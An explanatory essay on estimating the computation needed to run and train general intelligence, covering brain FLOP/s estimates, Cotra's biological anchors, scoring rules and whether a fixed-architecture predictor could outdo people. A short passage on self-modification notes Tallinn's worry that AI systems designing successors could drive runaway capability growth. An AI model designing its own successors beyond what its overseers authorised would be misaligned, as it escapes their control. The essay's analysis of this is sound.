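# How much computation general intelligence requires, and whether a fixed system can predict better than people

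## What is meant by computation, prediction and self-modification

General intelligence is the ability to do the full range of mental work that people do, such as holding a conversation, planning a journey or proving a theorem. The human brain is the one example everyone accepts, so attempts to forecast when machines will match it have often started by estimating how much computation a brain performs. The forecasters Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made early estimates and compared them with the growth of computer hardware. Estimates vary enormously, partly because neuroscience is incomplete and partly because researchers disagree about how efficient the brain is. Engineers could match an inefficient brain with far less computation than it uses, but might struggle to match a very efficient one at all.

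In a related dispute, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, argued over whether a program that only turns data into predictions could far surpass people without ever rewriting itself (*Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, 2011, and the emails that followed it). Unclear terms confuse both disputes, so the definitions come first.

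### Computation and what it pays for

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers. These are decimal numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine does each second, so it relates to FLOP as speed relates to distance. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day performs roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. Informal comparisons often set the brain's FLOP/s beside the total FLOP used to train a model, but a rate and a total can't be compared directly.

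"The computation that general intelligence requires" can mean the computation needed to run a generally intelligent system, to train it, or to find its design.

Running compute is the computation needed to use the system once it exists. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. A rate that is enough may still be higher than the minimum. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to make a bridge but not how few a cleverer builder would need. FLOP/s also leave out memory and the speed at which data moves in and out of it, and either can limit a machine's performance.

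Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual rule of thumb. A network uses about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one piece of input. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice that amount, so training on an example takes about three times as much compute as running the network on it without training.

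The first Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, used about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP to process each token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all, which took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same amount of computation could have run the finished network on more than 22 billion tokens. A computer that can easily run a general intelligence may therefore be unable to train one.

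Before the final training run, developers use computation to find a design worth training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies' spending on research computing with its own estimates of what their final training runs cost. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave hardware idle more often. A rival who learns what worked can skip much of the search, but still needs the computation to run the network.

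In a 2020 draft report that Epoch AI summarised, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the computation behind one human upbringing is around 10²⁸ FLOP, after allowing for human engineering being less efficient than nature's. She estimated the total for all nervous systems since the first neurons at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, ten trillion times as much. Which estimate is more relevant depends on how much of evolution's search engineers would have to repeat.

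### How to score a prediction

A predictor is any system that takes in data and gives probabilities for what nobody has yet observed. It may be a person, a weather model or a language model guessing the next word. One outcome seldom settles whether a forecast was good, since a dry day after a 70% forecast of rain proves very little. Evaluators therefore score many forecasts and take the average. Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster gives to an event, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two common scores are:

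- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Log loss: −ln(*p*) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | happens | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 90% | happens | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 70% | does not happen | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | does not happen | 0.81 | 2.30 |

The bolder forecast gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong. Suppose such events happen seven times in ten. A forecaster who always answers 70% will average a Brier score of 0.21, and one who always answers 90% will average 0.25. On log loss the averages are 0.61 and 0.76. Every other fixed answer also averages worse than 70% on both scores. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a score strictly proper when the true probability always averages better than any other forecast,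 as it does with both of these. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) give the absolute difference between forecast and outcome as an example of a sensible-looking score that lacks this property. On that measure the best answer here would be 100%, which averages 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the honest forecast of 70%.

The 0.21 is also the lowest average error possible for a predictor that knows only that such events happen seven times in ten, however much computation it has. Irreducible uncertainty is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor with the available information, so only new information can lower it.

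The Brier score and log loss treat extreme confidence differently. A forecaster who gives a 99.9% probability to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.998, not much worse than the 0.81 for a failed forecast of 90%. The log loss is 6.9, three times as large as for the failed 90% forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders even with unlimited data, so a claim that a system predicts "better than people" must specify the score. Researchers on language models mostly use log loss, often reported as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty was about the same as in an even choice among ten possible words.

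Old and new Brier scores can be on different scales, so they may need converting before they are compared. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) added the squared gap between forecast and outcome for rain to the same squared gap for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The paper's ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale, which runs from 0 to 1. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. That forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated, because events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, but the forecasts would not have distinguished wet days from dry ones.

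### Degrees of change

A language model that forecasts elections might run inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that searches the news, runs several copies of the model and combines their answers. Together, the model and scaffold can change in at least six ways.

| What changes | In the election forecaster | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of memory | It files new polls and looks them up later | No |
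| In-context learning | It reads fifty past races in its input and adjusts its answers, with its weights frozen | No |
| Weights, through an outside procedure | Engineers train it further on last year's results | No |
| A separate program, as a tool | It writes a simulation of the count, runs it and reads the output | No |
| Its own code | It rewrites its scaffold, its network layout or its learning rule | Yes |
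| A successor | It designs a different forecaster to take its place | Not strictly |

Self-modification here means that a system changes its own program, architecture or learning rule. A system that never changes its own design has a fixed architecture, even if people keep training its weights.

Other papers define self-modification more broadly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write software, counts lasting changes to memory, skills and tools as self-evolution, but at a shallower level than changes to architecture or weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) is similarly broad. By that standard, a forecaster that keeps notes on its mistakes and does better as a result is already evolving. Like the table, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* does not count a program that an agent writes to solve a task as a change to the agent.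 It classes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, as task-solving.

The distinction between using a tool and self-modification is less clear when the forecaster keeps the tool. A simulation that the forecaster writes, runs once and discards is plainly a tool. If the forecaster adds the same simulation to its scaffold to use for every later election, it has changed its own program, which counts as self-modification.

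Weights also make self-modification hard to define. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes a network's weights as its program. In most networks the weights stay fixed after training, but the paper presents one that keeps rewriting all its weights while it runs. This is self-modification on any reasonable reading. Yet *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) proves that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can produce exactly the same outputs.

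In the proof, the frozen network's memory holds the self-modifying network's changing weights. At each step the frozen network reads them, does the calculation that the other network would have done, and writes the new values back. A frozen network can therefore produce any behaviour that a self-modifying one can. This requires the frozen network to be large enough and someone to set its weights suitably, so the two kinds of network can still differ in size, the computation they need and how easy they are to train.

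Much of the argument between Karnofsky and Tallinn depends on what counts as self-modification. If writing a tool counts, almost no capable predictor is fixed. If only rewriting its own code counts, a predictor can stay fixed while giving its users the design for a better one. Tallinn noticed this gap and remarked that one system programming another might be enough for runaway growth in machine ability. Someone worried about safety may reasonably treat designing a successor and rewriting oneself as the same thing. But the distinction matters when asking whether a fixed system can predict better than people, because the answer depends on how well the original system predicted before it designed anything.

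### Four senses of "efficient"

People who call the brain efficient may be referring to its energy use. It runs on about 20 watts, so if it does the equivalent of Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule.

Neurons are much slower than computer chips. Carlsmith estimates that an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, while a chip's clock ticks billions of times a second. The brain reaches its total computation by running about 10¹¹ neurons in parallel.

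The amount of data needed to learn is a separate matter. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. People seem to need far less data by this measure, but they also start life with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that counts as training, human learning looks less efficient.

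Lastly, the quality of the method is how good an answer a system gets from a given amount of computation and data. A person takes a few minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does more than 10¹⁷ operations in that time, for a task that needs a couple of hundred single-digit steps. The brain would look much more efficient at recognising a face.

A brain can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because the measures trade off, and because evolution could improve some things more easily than others. Slow firing, for example, saves energy but reduces speed. Carlsmith notes that evolution also worked under limits on volume, energy and genome size, and could not redesign the brain from scratch. It may have made the parts nearly optimal but left the overall method inefficient. So an argument that neurons are close to the physical limit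 on energy per operation does not show that human reasoning is close to any limit, and evidence that people reason badly does not show that engineers can build a neuron that uses less energy.

### The two questions

Researchers disagree about how much computation it takes to run, train and discover a general intelligence. Some hold that the brain, as a working example, gives a usable estimate. Others think human cognition is so inefficient that a well-designed machine could manage with much less computation. A third group replies that the brain already works near physical limits, which leaves machines little room to do the same work with less.

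Karnofsky holds that a system with a fixed architecture would predict the world better than people can, without ever altering itself, if it had a prediction method as good as the human one, better hardware and more data. Tallinn thinks the strongest systems are more likely to come from using early versions to write later ones, because they are easier to build that way.

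## The case for estimating from the human brain

The human brain does every kind of work that counts as general intelligence, in about a litre and a half of tissue. If what it contributes is information processing, then a computer that does as much processing, with the right software, could do the same work. Counting the brain's useful operations would therefore give an amount of computation that is enough for general intelligence, even if we don't know how to write the software. Counting them is the hard part. One method is to measure the computation used by a program that can already do the job of a small piece of the nervous system, then scale up to the whole brain. Another is to count the signals that pass between the brain's cells.

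### Moravec and the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges and movement in its own patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP is small compared with the other uncertainties.

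Estimates of the brain's computation that scale up from the retina depend on the choice of multiplier. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls an estimate of 10¹² operations per second from the early 1970s, which compared switching in brains with switching in circuits. In the 1980s, scaling up from the retina by number of neurons gave 10¹³. In the 1990s, scaling by volume instead raised the estimate to 10¹⁴, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

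Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

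Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computer speed was the bottleneck. Progress might not follow hardware at all in fields where the bottleneck was knowledge. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and takes both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, in effect conceding that hardware is only part of the requirement.

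In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. The retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical but thought the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to do more computation per volume than the rest of the brain, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain may have evolved better designs because it doesn't have that constraint, which would make the estimate too low.

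Kurzweil's estimates overlap with Moravec's but run higher. In 1999 he multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he scaled up from models of particular brain regions to get 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and allowed up to 10¹⁹ for a simulation that would preserve someone's personality. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what copying a brain's workings would take. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists their results for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible: 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the cells' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10²⁵ for their metabolism too. These figures are compatible with Moravec's because his are for a substitute that does the same job as the brain's parts without reproducing them.

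### Counting the brain's signals

The most thorough estimate so far is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), the full report behind the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s figure. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, tried four methods, and trusted the "mechanistic" one most.

This method starts from how neurons communicate. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre that branches out to other neurons. Where a branch meets another neuron, at a synapse, the spike nudges the receiving cell's voltage up or down, and if the voltage crosses a threshold that cell fires in turn. Whatever else goes on inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that gets the signals right can therefore leave out most of the biology. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

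| Factor | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| FLOP to model each arrival | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 times |

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 10¹⁵.

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier writers assumed. Some used 100 spikes per second, which alone would raise the estimate of the brain's computation at least a hundredfold. Carlsmith bases this lower rate mainly on evidence about the brain's energy use. One study of the cortex estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second and calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

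The FLOP per spike accounts for as much of the spread as the other two factors combined. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on which details matter to performance, and better counting won't reveal that. The low figure of 1 comes from treating each arriving spike as a single addition of the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. But the effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP to capture that. Carlsmith's 100 is more than enough for this, and also covers several models of learning, in which synapses strengthen or weaken with use.

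A computer modeling the brain also has to calculate when each neuron fires, and it may have to repeat that calculation many times a second, whether or not any spike arrives. For 10¹¹ neurons, a very simple rule requires about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and a popular simplified model requires about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, require about 10¹⁷, but Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to regard that much detail as unnecessary.

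The assumption that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives matters more than any row of the table. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. A 2020 study found that predicting the output of one detailed model of a cortical neuron took a seven-layer artificial network, which needed around 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. At that rate per neuron, the whole brain would need about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith replies that a smaller network might do as well, and that the computation needed to predict a system is a poor guide to how much the system itself can compute. For example, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though nobody could use the hurricane in place of a supercomputer.

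The range may also be too high. Carlsmith applies the same method to a V100, a graphics processor with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, each switching up to 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might budget one FLOP for each transistor on each tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, so counting parts at too low a level would overstate its power 200,000 times. We may make the same mistake with the brain, since the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways.

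The example is weaker than it seems, because an engineer who models a chip's transistors knows that transistors are what matter, while nobody knows that about neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doubts that a shortage of FLOP/s is the main obstacle, but the failure shows that people had little ability to test whether a model of a given size captures what a nervous system does.

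### Three cross-checks

The "functional" method generalises Moravec's approach. Some artificial networks predict the retina's output more accurately than edge detection does. They use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight, partly because those networks may use more computation than the task requires.

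Carlsmith gives somewhat more weight to an estimate based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that begins to interpret signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle case supposes that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that it occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the whole brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. His other cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and the method mainly suggests that the mechanistic range is not far too low.

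The "limit" method estimates an upper bound from the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. At that limit, an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The bound isn't strict, because the brain might compute in steps quite unlike FLOP, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower.

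The last method estimates the brain's computation from how fast it moves signals. A processor that can't move data fast enough sits idle, so the rate of communication is a clue to the amount of computing. AI Impacts estimated the brain's rate and applied the ratio of computing to communication found in a handful of supercomputers to get between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It had not investigated whether brains share that ratio. In a looser comparison, Paul Christiano found that the brain's communication looked no better than a single V100's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

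Most of these figures fall within a few orders of magnitude of 10¹⁵, though this agreement partly reflects how the estimates were made. Carlsmith says he started from one FLOP per spike and then noted what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover, so the similar ranges for synapses, firing and learning are not independent findings. The experts who agreed to talk may also have leaned towards lower numbers. He allows for this in his overall view. He judges 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at under 10%. This leaves a wide range, but the more extreme emulation figures look unlikely to be necessary.

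### From running to training

The computation needed to run a brain does not include the computation needed to produce one. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on supercomputers with perhaps 1,000 times the robots' own power, but he did not estimate the total computation this would take. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy tried to estimate the total for training "transformative AI". *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's plain-language summary, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for instance by automating the work behind scientific progress. Epoch AI explains that Cotra took the brain as proof that a general intelligence can be trained with as much computation as "trained" the brain. Since "training a brain" could mean several things, she used six hypotheses, or anchors, three of which were variants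 of one idea.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra's allowance for less efficient human engineering multiplies this by about 10,000, which gives her figure of around 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor is the total for all nervous systems in history, and round numbers reproduce it. Suppose that at a typical moment about 10²¹ animals were alive, most of them as simple as a small worm, and that each nervous system performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s. A billion years is a little over 10¹⁶ seconds, so

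10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Nearly all of this comes from tiny creatures such as worms, so the size of the human brain hardly affects it, and it depends mainly on how many of those creatures there were and for how long.

The genome anchor assumes that the genome stores the results of evolution compactly. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 million bytes. Cotra supposed that a machine might have one adjustable parameter per byte and run at the speed of a brain, and that each trial of a design might last a lifetime, as it does in evolution. If training took roughly one trial per parameter, at about 10²⁴ FLOP per trial, the total would be a little under 10³³ FLOP. This is far below the evolution figure because it assumes a much more efficient search.

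Cotra put most weight on the neural network anchors, the three variants of one idea. They borrow only the brain's running cost from biology, and take the amount of training data from experience with artificial networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, which she calls the horizon, is how long a system must act before its performance can be judged. This is about a second for guessing the next word, but may be years for running a company. Suppose, for illustration, that a network performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and learns from 10¹⁵ examples. If each example lasts a second, the total is 10³¹ FLOP, and if each lasts a day, it is about 10³⁶. The three variants cover short, medium and long horizons, from about a second to about thirty years, so this one unknown can shift the answer by nine orders of magnitude,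 much more than uncertainty about the brain's FLOP/s does.

Cotra gave the neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% went to the possibility that none of them would be enough.

### Whether biology tells engineers anything

The most common objection is that the brain shows how much computation is enough for general intelligence, but not how much is required. Carlsmith accepts this, and readers who think human thought is wasteful will expect a well-designed program to need far less. Christiano partly answered the objection by arguing that at least some human tasks probably occupy most of the brain and use methods close to the best possible. A machine that had to match people at everything would have to match them at those tasks too, and so would need a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith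 did not investigate this claim, and nobody has identified such a task, so the brain remains much better evidence for an upper bound on the computation required than for a lower bound.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, went further in a 2021 essay, arguing that forecasts of this type have never worked and that there is no reason they should. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict general intelligence for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power in unrelated ways, so there is no reason to expect them to need the same amount. Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for computation, because engineers will use FLOP differently than evolution did, quite possibly with a method that nobody had invented when the forecast was made.

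The comparison with watts weakens Carlsmith's estimate less than Cotra's. Watts measure what a machine consumes, whereas FLOP/s are at least meant to measure the work it does, and a computer able to reproduce the brain's signalling would have enough computing power whatever method its designers chose. Estimates of training computation lack this support, because nothing ties the amount that evolution or a childhood took to the amount that a different learning procedure will take. Cotra's neural network anchors partly avoid this problem because their data requirement comes from machine learning, but they still assume that the finished system must be about as large as a brain.

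The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors*. According to *Bio Anchors*, an online digest of that review, Yudkowsky reluctantly offered his own view. He thought Moravec's forecast was wrong because it ignored training, and that the right anchor for training lies between evolution, which finds good designs by chance, and childhood, in which a capable mind learns as much as it can from experience. He expected new methods to make AI training less like evolution and more like childhood. His view falls within Cotra's range, but he objects to treating any point in that range as a forecast.

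In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky also agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard, but he still values the method for the limits it sets. In a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra's report with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress, and finds that most of its assumptions held up better than those of its challengers. But the report's central forecast, for the 2050s, no longer looks plausible, and estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If the anchors work better as upper limits than as best guesses, we would expect them to give dates that are too late, as this one appears to be.

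The highest ceiling, 10⁴¹ FLOP, includes the computation done by the brains of evolving animals but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rerunning evolution inside a computer would require both, and that the environment could take more computation than the brains. Cotra acknowledges in her draft that such an environment would take far more computation than stored text or a simple video game. The objection is serious for a literal rerun of evolution, but less so if engineers can train on records of the real world or on simulations that keep only the features that matter.

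The other weakness is that evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens. If only one Earth-like planet in a million ever produced intelligent life, a large enough universe would still contain some observers. But engineers repeating the search would expect to run it a million times, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

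Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence free of this bias. Crows and octopuses solve problems cleverly, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago, before any of them had much of a brain. People would exist even if crows and octopuses were stupid, so the animals' intelligence suggests that evolution reaches that level fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. Engineers can skip the steps that came before nervous systems, such as the origin of life, however improbable those steps were.

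The remaining step, from clever animals to human thought, happened only once as far as anyone knows, but its timing is some evidence that it was not extremely improbable. If the step would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable, then on the rare planets where it did happen, it should typically have taken a large share of the time available. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago, while Earth has been habitable for billions of years.

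The weight to give the remaining doubt depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, your existence favours theories on which there are more observers like you, and so theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Someone who takes this view can largely set the problem of luck aside. On a rival view, your existence equally supports any theory that predicts at least some observers, so the figure of 10⁴¹ needs an allowance for luck. The evidence from other animals and from timing limits the size of that allowance but doesn't determine it.

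## The case that human cognition is far from efficient

If the brain makes poor use of its computation, a well-designed mind could need far less, or do far more with the same amount. In the exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn, an email that Tallinn sent on 21 June 2011 gives four reasons to think that human cognition leaves a lot of room for improvement:

- It is very recent in evolutionary terms, so evolution has probably not finished improving it.
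- Evolution worked under severe constraints. It had to build a computer out of unsuitable materials, in a body that does many things besides think.
- Evolution selected for the survival of genes, and good thinking matters to that only indirectly. Tallinn took the many known biases in human reasoning as a sign of this.
- A non-human mind would have different abilities, such as following extremely long chains of inference, so it would probably find easy improvements that people miss.

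Evolution has had the least time to improve abstract thought. It refined eyes and limbs over hundreds of millions of years, but science is only a few centuries old, too recent for the brain to have adapted to it.

Old constraints may also explain why people pursue only one line of thought at a time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) suggests that human thought reuses circuits that first steered small animals towards food. Such an animal was in only one place at a time and could move in only one direction, so its brain had no reason to pursue several plans at once. Chess grandmasters still consider candidate moves one by one, although a player who could follow a thousand lines in parallel would have a huge advantage.

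### Ten bits per second

Neurons fire slowly. The psychologist George Miller found that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, give or take two, and *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the limits of human thinking, lists this limit among the mind's bottlenecks. Such constraints make behaviour slow, and Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second.

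One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking one item out of a thousand takes about ten bits. For typing, the estimate starts with an expert who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word averages five characters. English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit. Multiplying gives

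2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason for the low rate. In memory contests and blindfolded Rubik's cube races, officials time how long a competitor studies the material before doing anything with it, and the rates come out similar:

| Task | Information and time | Bits per second |
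|---|---|---|
| Memorising a scrambled cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Some everyday activities are faster than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list 39 bits per second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Typing is slower. An average typist manages 51 words a minute (Zimmer 2024, The New York Times), or about 4 bits per second. The figure of 10 is therefore accurate only to within a factor of about five. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between what people take in and what they use. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards all but about one bit in every 100 million.

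Critics object mainly to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) makes a related point about the Rubik's cube. A solver makes only a few choices a second, but each turn also takes finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch, which the estimate doesn't count. On this view, the 10 bits measure only the slowest and most compressed part of the system.

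A low rate of choices is also weak evidence of how much computation goes into each choice. A chess position usually offers 30 or 40 legal moves, so a move carries about five bits. If Deep Blue took three minutes over a move, it produced about 0.03 bits per second, hundreds of times less than a typist, while running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second. That low output doesn't show that most of the instructions were unnecessary.

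The mismatch between the brain's size and what it has to store and decide is better evidence of waste. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain can store up to 50 terabytes, assuming 10¹⁴ synapses at about five bits each. But the genome holds less than a gigabyte, and someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a century would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The brain's capacity is about 10,000 times what those two sources could fill. Unconscious learning might add more, though Zheng and Meister know of no convincing account of how.

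In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister says that no useful theory explains why the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, needs a billion neurons. Computer models can make decisions with a few thousand. Insects have about a millionth as many neurons as people, yet *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* reports that they handle a wide range of cognitive tasks and that some learn by watching others. However, Meister suggests that the extra neurons may be what lets people switch quickly between very different tasks, such as checking a mirror and reading a speedometer.

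If the brain is wasteful, the problem is more likely to be how its neurons are organised than the neurons themselves. Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are poor components. A neuron can convey about two bits per spike, and a single neuron in a monkey's brain can tell two images apart as precisely as the whole monkey can.

### Simple formulas against expert judges

Decades of research support Tallinn's point about biases. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting such things as how well a student will do or whether a released prisoner will reoffend. An expert can study the facts and form an opinion, or a clerk can put the facts into a formula. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's conclusion. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one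 the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), is the largest later review and covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the expert in 8, while the other 65 were roughly level. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Training and experience made no measurable difference to how the experts compared with the formulas, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people concerned.

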